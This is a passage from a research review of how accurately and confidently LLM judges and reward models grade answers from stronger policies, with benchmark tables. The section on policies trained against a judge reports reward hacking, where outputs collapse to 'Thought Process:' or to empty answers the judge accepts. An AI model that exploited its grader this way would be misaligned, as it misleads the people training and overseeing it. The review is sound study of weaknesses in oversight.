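How well a model solved the problems predicted how well it judged answers only on questions of medium difficulty, where the correlation was above 0.9. On the hard mathematics problems mentioned above, Qwen3-32B solved many more than Qwen2.5-72B, but their balanced accuracy as judges was nearly the same, about 0.7. None of the models was far ahead of the strongest policies, though, so the result doesn't show that a much stronger judge would also fail.

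### Comparing two answers

Accuracy falls much less when a judge chooses between a right answer and a wrong one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu et al., 2025) tests whether a judge trained on the answers of older models can grade those of newer ones. Its main dataset, DeepScaleR, contains 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The weak policies solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt, and the strong ones solved 42% to 50%.

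Every test item was a pair of answers from the same policy, one right and one wrong. The base rate was therefore always 50%, and the judge couldn't use differences in style between two models as a clue. The weak and strong test sets contained the same questions, and none of the judges graded its own answers.

The researchers trained three judges in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the judge to imitate correct judgements written by GPT-4o. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to prefer the correct judgement in pairs of correct and incorrect ones. The third method combined the two. A verdict counted as right only if the judge picked the correct answer in both orders of the answers, so random guessing would score 25% and always picking the first answer would score 0.

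The table gives the percentage of right verdicts on DeepScaleR questions that the judges had not seen in training.

| Judge | Recipe | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
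| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT + DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT + DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT + DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

All nine judges trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones. The drops ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 points and averaged 3.6.

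The strong policies' answers seem to have been harder to grade even before the judges were trained. The three untrained models scored 30.8%, 33.8% and 40.8% on weak answers and 27.8%, 29.1% and 38.0% on strong ones, an average drop of 3.5 points, almost the same as after training. Training on weak answers made the judges better at grading both kinds of answer but left the gap between them about as large. This complicates Singh and colleagues' explanation, which attributes the drops after training to the difference between the training answers and the test answers.

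On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, judge accuracy fell in all six comparisons, but by only 0.1 to 1.8 points. Each test set had about 2,500 pairs, so the difference between two of these accuracies has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, and no single drop is clearly different from zero. The researchers suggest that the effect is weaker for knowledge questions than for long mathematical reasoning.

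The drop of a few points is much smaller than the 51-point fall in Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate, partly because the true negative rate covers only wrong answers, where the loss of accuracy was concentrated. The format probably matters too. A judge that would accept both answers separately may still prefer the correct one when it sees them together, because it can compare the two. The policies in the two experiments also differed, and neither experiment tested a judge on the same answers in both formats, so the size of the format's effect is unknown.

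### Retraining on strong answers

Training the judge on strong answers from the start removed the drop in most cases. Eight of the nine judges trained this way scored higher on strong answers than on weak ones (last two columns of the table). The exception was Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning alone.

Judges trained on strong answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on strong answers than judges trained on weak ones. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised accuracy by at most 2 points, while the two recipes with DPO raised it by at least 4. The largest gain was for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe. In the paper's text, the 7.6-point gain is attributed to Mistral-24B with DPO, but the accuracies in the appendix give a gain of 4.4 points for that judge. On weak answers, the judges trained on strong answers ranged from 3.3 points less accurate to 2.1 points more accurate than those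 trained on weak ones, so a team that still grades older models would lose little accuracy by switching.

Continuing to train the old judge on strong answers takes less compute than training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with one more pass through the data using DPO. On new questions, accuracy on strong answers rose by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, and didn't change for Ministral-8B. All three stayed about 4 points below judges trained on strong answers from scratch. For the two Mistral models, the difference in accuracy between weak and strong answers shrank to less than a point, but mainly because the judges had become less accurate on weak answers.

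New questions often reduced judge accuracy more than new policies did. Mistral-24B, trained on strong answers with the combined recipe, scored 81.3% on fresh answers to questions from its training set but 71.1% on unseen questions from the same dataset. A retrained judge may therefore look better than it is if the test reuses its training questions.

### Grading frontier models' proofs

The policies in those experiments were much weaker than the best models of their time. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Most of the problems asked for a proof rather than a short answer. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, and marked 1,080 as correct and 780 as incorrect. They counted every step that relied on an earlier mistake as incorrect.

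The researchers tested 29 judges, and the weaker ones marked almost every step as correct. The table shows five of the 29 on two tasks. In the first, the judge labels the steps, and the score is its balanced accuracy. In the second, the judge names the first incorrect step or reports that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, which is low if either accuracy is low.

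| Judge | Balanced accuracy on steps | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | First-error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 94% | 79% | 69.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 97% | 44% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.0 | 97% | 15% | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 90% | 22% | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3 | 98% | 10% | 2.5 |

The two percentage columns are calculated from averages in the paper. If $m$ is the ordinary mean of the true positive and true negative rates and $h$ is their harmonic mean, the rates are $m\pm\sqrt{m(m-h)}$. The larger is assumed to be the true positive rate, in line with the paper's finding that judges are too lenient.

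Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Its first-error score of 78.3 was one of the best on ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark, but it scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify.

Stronger policies alone can't explain these falls, because the questions also became harder and mostly required proofs. The process reward model faced a further change in its task. Pandit and colleagues point out that such models estimate whether a step could lead to the right final answer, not whether the step is justified. A proof can contain a plausible step that would earn no credit in an olympiad because the solver hasn't proved it.

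The results for each policy are more informative, since all three policies attempted the same pool of problems. The same three models also served as the judges in this comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest policy, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and its mistakes were the easiest for all three judges to catch. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions. A policy's success rate is therefore only a rough guide to how hard its errors are to catch.

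Some frontier answers can still be judged well: GPT-5 rejected about four in five of the wrong steps, while Qwen2.5-72B rejected about one in seven. More reasoning also helped. The open model gpt-oss-120B's score for labelling steps, again a harmonic mean, rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over several short judgements had almost no effect for the smaller gpt-oss-20B. This suggests that a judge needs to examine each step for longer, and that repeating short judgements is no substitute.

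GPT-5 was both the strongest judge here and one of the strongest policies, so its result doesn't show how accurately it would grade policies much stronger than itself.

### Similarity as another explanation

A stronger policy may also resemble the judge more closely, and judges are more lenient with answers like their own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on 9 benchmarks. For 132 pairs of different models, they converted each model's solutions to numerical vectors and measured the similarity between the two. The judge accepted wrong answers more often when the pair's solutions were more similar, both within and across model families.

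That could explain some of the fall from 0.68 to 0.17, because the weaker policy in that comparison was a Llama model, while the stronger policy and the judge were both Qwen models. Similarity is unlikely to explain the general pattern, though, since nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' judges, which came from several families, showed the decline. Lu and colleagues didn't examine whether stronger policies become more similar to judges in general, so that remains possible.

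Their study also shows why replacing the judge with the newest model may not be enough. Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges overall, but they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. They accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families. Reasoning training also raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy as solvers by 35.4% on average while making them more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

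The researchers suspect this happens because newer models already check their work while they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama3 models. If a policy has already removed the errors it can recognise, the same model acting as judge will find few of the errors that remain. This is still a hypothesis, because counting phrases can't show whether the checks worked.

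Across the nine benchmarks, judges were more accurate on tasks that the models solved more often. This seems to contradict the idea that judges struggle with better policies, but it compares easy tasks with hard ones, not strong policies with weak ones on the same task. Easier tasks have a higher base rate of correct answers, which can raise overall accuracy even if wrong answers are no easier to catch.

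Judges also helped more on Sudoku puzzles, logic problems and mathematics than on factual questions. Sudoku puzzles and logic problems can take a very long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished solution against the rules, whereas checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A judge that really applies the rules should be less affected by a stronger policy, because a persuasive explanation can't change whether a completed Sudoku grid satisfies them. Lu and colleagues didn't test this prediction by varying the policy's strength within a task.

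### When the policy trains against the judge

All of these experiments used policies whose training had finished. During reinforcement learning, the policy can also learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of grading errors in this kind of training, note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers. They do report that one process reward model became less accurate as the policy trained, when the developers didn't update it along with the policy.

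In the survey's most extreme cases, the policy didn't get better at all. One judge tended to accept answers that began with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. After a policy was trained against it, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, and the policy mostly produced empty answers that the judge accepted.

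In these runs, the judge's accuracy collapsed because the policy had found a weakness in the judge, so a fall in accuracy during training doesn't by itself show that the policy has become stronger. Distinguishing a stronger policy from one that exploits the judge requires an independent measure of the policy's ability, such as an answer key not used in training.

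## How confident are judges when they are wrong?

Judges often give wrong verdicts with high confidence, though the rate depends heavily on the judge and the task. On one benchmark, 2% of GPT-6's verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong, compared with 80% of a small Mistral model's. The studies below show how overconfident judges are to begin with, and on what kinds of answer. They used fixed sets of answers, so they can't show how confidence changes as a policy improves.

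### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

JudgeBench is a benchmark that tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer, rather than whether it matches people's preferences in style. Its paired answers cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and the wrong answer in each pair contains a subtle error. GPT-4o wrote the 350 pairs in the main set, and a Claude model wrote a second set of 270.

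Tian and colleagues ran 14 models as judges on 350 pairs. They recorded each judge's stated confidence, its agreement over ten runs and, for eight of the models, its token probabilities. The table shows eight of the 14 judges, and its accuracies come from the runs with stated confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | ECE, token probability | Accuracy + stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
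| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.118 | 0.130 | – | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.160 | 0.185 | – | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.180 | 0.345 | – | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 0.474 | 0.543 | 0.535 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.742 | 0.689 | 0.646 | 0.95 |

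The last column adds each judge's accuracy to its ECE. This sum is an upper limit on the judge's mean stated confidence, because mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE. The two are equal if no bin is underconfident. The sum lies between 0.82 and 0.95 for 13 of the 14 judges, although their accuracies range from 20% to 77%. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.70. Most of the 13 seem to have stated roughly the same average confidence however accurate they were, so their calibration differed mainly because their accuracy did.

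Two DeepSeek models show the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1 reasons at length before it answers. R1 was 27 points more accurate than V3 on JudgeBench, and its ECE was a third as large. Accuracy plus ECE was nearly the same for both, at 0.89 and 0.86. R1's better calibration therefore seems to come from making fewer mistakes, with little change in its stated confidence.

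None of the three ways of measuring confidence worked best for all 14 judges. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement for nine of them. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64% of the pairs with either method, but its ECE was nearly twice as high with agreement, probably because it repeated the same verdict in almost every run. For DeepSeek-R1 and the two smaller models distilled from it, agreement gave the better estimate.

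Tian and colleagues also report the accuracy of ten judges' most confident verdicts. GPT-4.1 stated a confidence of 90% or more for 38% of its verdicts, and 17% of those were wrong. Llama-3.3-70B was this confident in 43% of its verdicts, and 46% of those were wrong, which is barely better than chance. Mistral-Nemo was this confident in 89% of its verdicts, and 80% of those were wrong. These figures also include any verdicts with a confidence below 10%, which are probably rare. For five other judges, between 9% and 29% of the most confident verdicts were wrong, but two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which model.

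Raising the confidence threshold from 90% to 95% improved accuracy much more for some judges than for others. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was right on 71% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence and 86% of those it gave with at least 95%. Llama-3.3-70B was right on just over half at both thresholds.

The overconfidence in these results may be exaggerated. Four of the 14 judges scored well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and Tian and colleagues don't explain why. Such scores could result from counting a verdict as right only if the judge picks the correct answer in both orders of presentation. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested two of the same models on JudgeBench's 350 GPT-4o pairs and scored only one order. GPT-4.1 was right on 72% of the pairs and GPT-4.1 mini on 64%, both about eight points higher than Tian and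 colleagues found. The prompts also differed, so the scoring rule may not explain the higher scores. But if the stricter rule is the reason, part of the gap between confidence and accuracy arises because the judge's confidence refers to one choice while the accuracy depends on two.

The newest judges make far fewer mistakes on JudgeBench than the older models. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 were right on 93% of the pairs, GPT-5.4 on 91% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 89%. The older models' results are therefore a poor guide to how many confident mistakes a current frontier judge would make on this benchmark.

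### Programs that look correct

Confident mistakes are much more common in some subjects than in others. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) compared five subjects using a decision model, a judge that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Both work for FuturixAI, which built this judge from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge received a question and one answer, without a reference answer, and returned the probability that the answer was correct.

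For each subject, the researchers used 1,024 answers from four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, IFEval tests whether an answer follows explicit instructions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MBPP+ asks for short Python programs. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Test | Correct answers | Answers scored above 0.9 | Share of those that were correct | Share of all wrong answers scored above 0.9 |
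|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 36% | 128 | 87% | 3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 224 | 94% | 3% |
| IFEval | 50% | 197 | 91% | 3% |
| GPQA | 39% | 49 | 76% | 2% |
| MBPP+ | 60% | 487 | 74% | 31% |

Answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were wrong about equally often on GPQA and MBPP+, but there were many more of them on MBPP+. On GPQA, only 49 answers scored that high, and about 12 of them were wrong. Because the sample is so small, the 76% accuracy is uncertain by about 12 points either way. On MBPP+, the judge scored almost half of the programs above 0.9, including roughly 127 wrong ones. A developer who accepted every program scored above 0.9 would let through nearly a third of all the faulty programs.

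Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the result on code to the judge reading programs without running them. A program counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test, and some tests cover unusual inputs. Suppose a function finds the largest number in a list by starting from 0 and replacing that value whenever it reaches a larger one. It works on most lists, but if every number is negative, it wrongly returns 0. Anyone who runs the function on such a list will see the mistake. A judge that only reads the code has to identify that input and work out the result, and nothing else in the program hints at the problem.

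This limitation doesn't affect all judges equally. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that also can't run code, was better than the decision model at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Li and colleagues' results suggest that step-by-step reasoning can partly replace running a program. They compared GPT-6, which reasons before it answers, with JEV, a commercial decision model that doesn't. Both were right on 99% to 100% of the pairs in which the bug was visible in the text. On programming problems where the judge had to trace what the code does, JEV was 21 points less accurate than GPT-6.

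JEV had the same weakness in other subjects. It was within about two points of GPT-6 when it could judge an answer directly from the text, for example by comparing it with a supplied document. It fell behind by 14 points on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, where a judge has to derive or check a result.

### When low confidence picks out the mistakes

A judge that makes many mistakes is still useful if it is unsure about them, because a developer can send the doubtful verdicts to a better judge. Li and colleagues tested whether JEV could be used this way. They also asked GPT-6 for a verdict and its own probability estimates. RewardBench, the easier of the two benchmarks in the table, contains pairs of chat, safety and reasoning answers.

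| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts among those at 0.9 or more | Share of all mistakes made at 0.9 or more | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV, RewardBench | 92.5% | 2.1% | 21% | 0.875 |
| GPT-6, RewardBench | 92.5% | 3.5% | 41% | 0.894 |
| JEV, JudgeBench | 78.6% | 6.5% | 12% | 0.745 |
| GPT-6, JudgeBench | 93.1% | 2.0% | 25% | 0.907 |

JEV got 75 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs wrong, but only nine of those verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more, partly because only 138 of all its verdicts reached that level. GPT-6 reached it in roughly 300 of its 350 verdicts, including about six of its 24 mistakes. A larger share of GPT-6's mistakes were therefore confident, but its higher AUROC shows that its confidence was better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones on JudgeBench.

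Other recent models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was 0.9 or higher on 53% of its RewardBench mistakes and 68% of its JudgeBench mistakes. It was more accurate than JEV on both benchmarks, so a more accurate judge isn't necessarily less confident when it's wrong.

The Claude pairs in JudgeBench give some indication of what happens when a different model writes the answers. With its probabilities averaged over the two orders, JEV's accuracy was 81% on 270 of the GPT-4o pairs and 71% on 170 of the Claude pairs. The share of verdicts at 0.9 or more was similar, at 35% and 37%. But the extra mistakes seem to have been mostly among JEV's less confident verdicts, because replacing only those verdicts with GPT-6's gave an accuracy of 93.5% on the Claude pairs, against 94.7% for GPT-6 alone. The questions in the two sets aren't matched, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to which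 model wrote the answers.

#### Mistakes in the answer key

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes at high confidence are errors in the benchmark's labels. HaluEval tests whether a judge can recognise answers that the supplied evidence doesn't support. JEV made 171 apparent mistakes there at a confidence of 0.9 or more, and GPT-6 made 296. A member of Li's team then reviewed the disputed items in a sample of 240 answers without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. After the labels were corrected, JEV's mistakes in the sample fell from 30 to 10 and GPT-6's from 32 to 4.

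Label errors distort calibration most for a judge that is nearly always right, because many of its apparent mistakes will be correct verdicts that deserved high confidence. On JudgeBench, the review supported the labels much more often. It supported GPT-6's verdict in 57 of its 69 disagreements with JEV, and JEV's in one.

#### Misleading style

JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. Li and colleagues tested this with RM-Bench, which presents the same correct and incorrect content in several styles. When the two answers shared a style, JEV was right on 85% of the pairs, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.84. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, accuracy fell to 77% and the AUROC to 0.76. Among verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or more, 7.9% were wrong when the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the correct answer was.

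GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 92% to 90% when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the correct one. The experiment changed how the answers were written but not their content, so it isolates one way a new policy can differ from an old one. It doesn't show that stronger policies write more elaborate wrong answers.

#### Answers with nothing to check them against

The clearest failure in Li and colleagues' study involved 200 general chat responses, which the judges had to check for false or unsupported claims without a source document. JEV and GPT-4.1 mini were each right on 54% of them, with mean confidences of 0.91 and 0.94, and GPT-5.4 was right on 56%, with a mean confidence of 0.96. All three were overconfident by roughly 40 percentage points. JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, so it was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

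The sample is small. Li and colleagues also used existing human labels without reviewing them, so label errors may account for part of the gap, though they would have to be very common to explain all of it. When the three judges instead checked summaries against the original documents, each agreed with 69% to 70% of the labels.

### Hallucinations and citations

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV and four other decision models on more kinds of error. The 9,852 items covered factual errors, fabricated facts, conflicts with a source document, contradictions within a response, and violations of instructions. For comparison, the study also asked gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model, for a verdict and probability estimates.

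All six judges were overconfident on average. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 12 points for four of the decision models, by 18 for OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, and by 16 for gpt-6-sol. The AUROC of the decision models' confidence averaged between 0.67 and 0.73, so their confidence helped to identify mistakes, but many went undetected. Gpt-6-luna gave 65% of its verdicts a confidence of 0.9 or more, and 23% of those were wrong. For conflicts with a source document, its accuracy was below 50% at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95.

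The share of a judge's mistakes made with high confidence depends partly on how often the judge reports high confidence at all. Gpt-6-sol made 69% of its mistakes at a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 10% for the decision model clef, but it also gave 88% of all its verdicts at that level, compared with 25% for clef. A judge that never reported more than 0.8 would make no mistakes at 0.9 or more, however bad its verdicts were. The confidences were also obtained differently, since gpt-6-sol stated its estimates in text while the decision models returned probabilities directly.

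These results look worse for the GPT-6 family than Li and colleagues' results on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 made only a quarter of its mistakes with a confidence of 0.9 or more. The two studies used different GPT-6 models and different tasks, so it isn't clear whether the models or the tasks caused the difference. For the decision models, though, Liu and colleagues found that the choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in the confidence gap, and the choice of model for only 15%.

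Results for citation checking are similarly mixed. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) asked 12 language models whether bibliographic references were real and accurate. The main test had 1,119 references, of which about 54% contained an error or didn't exist. The models had to answer from memory, without access to a database. The accuracies in the table are calculated from the share of bad references each model caught and the share of good ones it wrongly flagged.

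| Judge | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 88% | 0.041 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 88% | 0.052 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 0.202 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 69% | 0.297 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 63% | 0.316 | 0.95 |

The two Claude models were well calibrated on average, but eight of the 12 models had an ECE above 0.2, which Kim and colleagues call unreliable. The pattern from JudgeBench appears again. Accuracy plus ECE is between 0.90 and 0.99 for all 12 models, although their accuracies range from 63% to 88%. If the models were overconfident throughout, the less accurate ones were about as confident as the more accurate ones.

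Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost the same ECE but made opposite mistakes. Gemini accepted about half of the bad references, while DeepSeek rejected most of the good ones. A developer who knew only the ECE couldn't tell which problem the judge had.

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases reduced its ECE only from 0.190 to 0.175. It caught 97% of the bad references instead of 84%, but it also flagged more of the good ones, because it tended to treat a reference as fake if a single database didn't list it.

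Citation checking mostly tests memory, and the researchers made most of the bad references by altering real ones. The results are therefore less relevant than those on mathematics or code to a policy that makes subtle errors in a long argument.

### Hard questions and overconfidence

Psychologists have long described a hard–easy effect in people, who tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and may be underconfident on easy ones. This can happen even if their confidence matches their accuracy on average. Suppose a judge gives every verdict a confidence of 0.80, and half of the questions are easy and half are hard. If 95% of its verdicts on the easy questions and 65% on the hard ones are right, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but it is underconfident by 15 points on the easy half and overconfident by 15 points on the hard half.

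A judge still shows the effect if its confidence falls on hard questions, but by less than its accuracy does. If it is right on 95% of the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones, but reports confidence of 0.85 and 0.75, it is underconfident by 10 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 10 on the hard ones. The effect disappears only if confidence also falls by the full 30 points. Evaluators tend to move to harder benchmarks when policies improve, so they keep only the hard questions and see only the overconfidence.

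Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern in part. The decision models' mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 13 points for contradictions within a response and by 14 for violated instructions, compared with 7 or 8 points for the other three kinds of error. The best judges also had their lowest balanced accuracy on those two kinds. However, the items came from different datasets, so difficulty wasn't the only thing that varied, and the judges weren't underconfident on average on even the easiest kind. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge did show a reversal in reinforcement learning runs, where its scores were slightly too low on a mixed set of mathematics problems and too high on a hard set.

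Difficulty doesn't always lead to overconfidence. JudgeBench was hard for JEV, but its mean confidence there was only 0.80, close to its accuracy of about 80%. On the chat responses without a source document, its mean confidence was higher, at 0.91, even though its accuracy was only 54%. JEV's confidence seems to have reflected the difficulty of choosing between two worked answers, but not that of checking facts with nothing to compare them against.

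## Does confidence fall as far as accuracy?

No published experiment seems to have measured both the accuracy and the confidence of a single judge as it graded increasingly strong policies on the same questions. The closest experiments had mixed results. When researchers translated the summaries that a reward model was comparing, its accuracy fell much further than its confidence appears to have fallen. In a training run on mathematics problems, a judge's scores rose in line with the policy's slight improvement. A model that scores unfinished solutions was better calibrated for stronger policies on standard problems, but worse calibrated for them on competition problems.

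### The missing experiment

Zhou et al. and Singh et al. varied the strength of the policy but measured only the judges' verdicts, while the main studies of confidence used fixed sets of answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that nobody had measured whether a reward stays calibrated on a policy's own answers as they change during training. They then measured it, but with a policy far weaker than the judge.

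*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) has nearly the right design for this question. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered the same 320 questions, and eight open judges stated how likely each answer was to be correct. But two small models from different families can't show much about the effect of strength, and most of the judges were larger than both.

The most important case, where the model being graded is stronger than its judge, is also the least studied. A weaker judge may miss an error without any sign that it has done so, so a strong judge's calibration is a poor predictor of a weak judge's.

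Several of the studies below record the probability that an *answer* is correct instead of the judge's confidence in its verdict. Those probabilities should match the policy's accuracy rather than the judge's.

### Preference models in 2022

In 2022, Anthropic tested the calibration of its preference models, which were reward models for chat replies. Models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated on held-out comparisons, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. But the held-out comparisons came from the same policies as the training data, so the test didn't include a distribution shift.

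A later result from the same project did involve better policies. The final preference model matched people's choices in 74% of comparisons between replies from the original policies, 70% when each reply was the highest-scoring of several, and 67% when the policies had been trained with reinforcement learning. The preference model had trained on all three kinds of comparison, so the drop is probably not due to unfamiliar replies. Good replies may be harder to rank because they differ less.

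Two similar replies also tend to get similar scores, which brings the model's confidence closer to 0.5. Its confidence may therefore have fallen along with its accuracy, but the three accuracies alone don't show whether it fell as far.

During reinforcement learning, the preference model also predicted larger improvements in the policy than people's choices showed. Part of this error arose because the prompts used for the predictions differed from people's conversations with the policies. The rest may have arisen because the policies learned to write replies that the preference model overrated.

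### Translated and scrambled summaries

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measured one reward model's accuracy and calibration on inputs that deliberately differed from its training data. The model, built on the language model DeBERTa, chose the better of two summaries of a text. It was trained on English examples, so the researchers translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They averaged the results over the three languages.

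The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum is an upper limit on mean confidence, as it was for the judges on JudgeBench.

| What the researchers translated | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Source texts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

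Translating the summaries reduced accuracy by 6.6 points but mean confidence by only an estimated 1.1 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 5.5 points. Translating the source texts reduced accuracy by 2 points and mean confidence by an estimated 6 points or slightly less, so the reward model became less overconfident. These confidence estimates are approximate because they assume that every bin was overconfident, and some may have been underconfident.

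The translations give only two conditions to compare, so LeVine and colleagues also controlled the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words at different rates. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence and calibration got worse. As they changed more words, confidence fell sharply and caught up with the drop in accuracy. The reward model was better calibrated on heavily altered summaries than on the originals.

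Good calibration on heavily scrambled text is easy to achieve. If both summaries are nonsense, a reward model can't do much better than guessing, and its confidence will also be near 0.5 if it gives them similar scores. LeVine and colleagues also note that people's original preferences may no longer apply once the text has changed this much. The mild shift is more relevant, because the summaries were still readable and the reward model stayed too confident. Translating the summaries gave results similar to changing about 15% of the words.

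Changing the source text affected accuracy and confidence much less than changing the summaries did. Even a completely random source text reduced both less than the researchers expected. The reward model therefore seems to have judged the summaries largely without regard to whether they matched the source. This is worrying for a judge of stronger policies, because a stronger policy changes the responses while the prompts can stay the same.

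Neither experiment involved a stronger policy. Translation and random word changes make a response look less like the training data, and random word changes also make it worse. LeVine and colleagues don't claim that these random changes represent any real-world shift. But a stronger policy's wrong answer may look just like a good one from the training data. In that case, the judge's confidence might stay too high even after its accuracy has fallen a long way.

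### Scoring a policy while it trains

Agnihotri and Kapoor recorded a judge's scores while the policy it was grading improved. The judge was their 26-billion-parameter decision model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems, using the judge's probability that an answer was correct as the reward.

Before training began, the researchers used 1,024 labelled answers from four other models to fit a two-parameter correction to the judge's probabilities. They kept the judge and the correction fixed during training. At each of 100 training steps, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, or 25,600 answers in total. The researchers recorded which answers were right using an answer key that the judge never saw.

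They repeated the training with a second judge built from the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. This softmax judge took its probability from the tokens for the "correct" and "incorrect" options, while the first judge, the decision model, used a separately trained output layer. Both judges had the same prompt, the same answers from the four models and the same method of correction.

| | Decision model | Softmax judge |
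|---|---|---|
| ECE on the four other models' answers | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| ECE on the policy's answers during training | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Mean score minus the policy's accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Brier score during training | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC for correct and incorrect answers | 0.956 | 0.943 |

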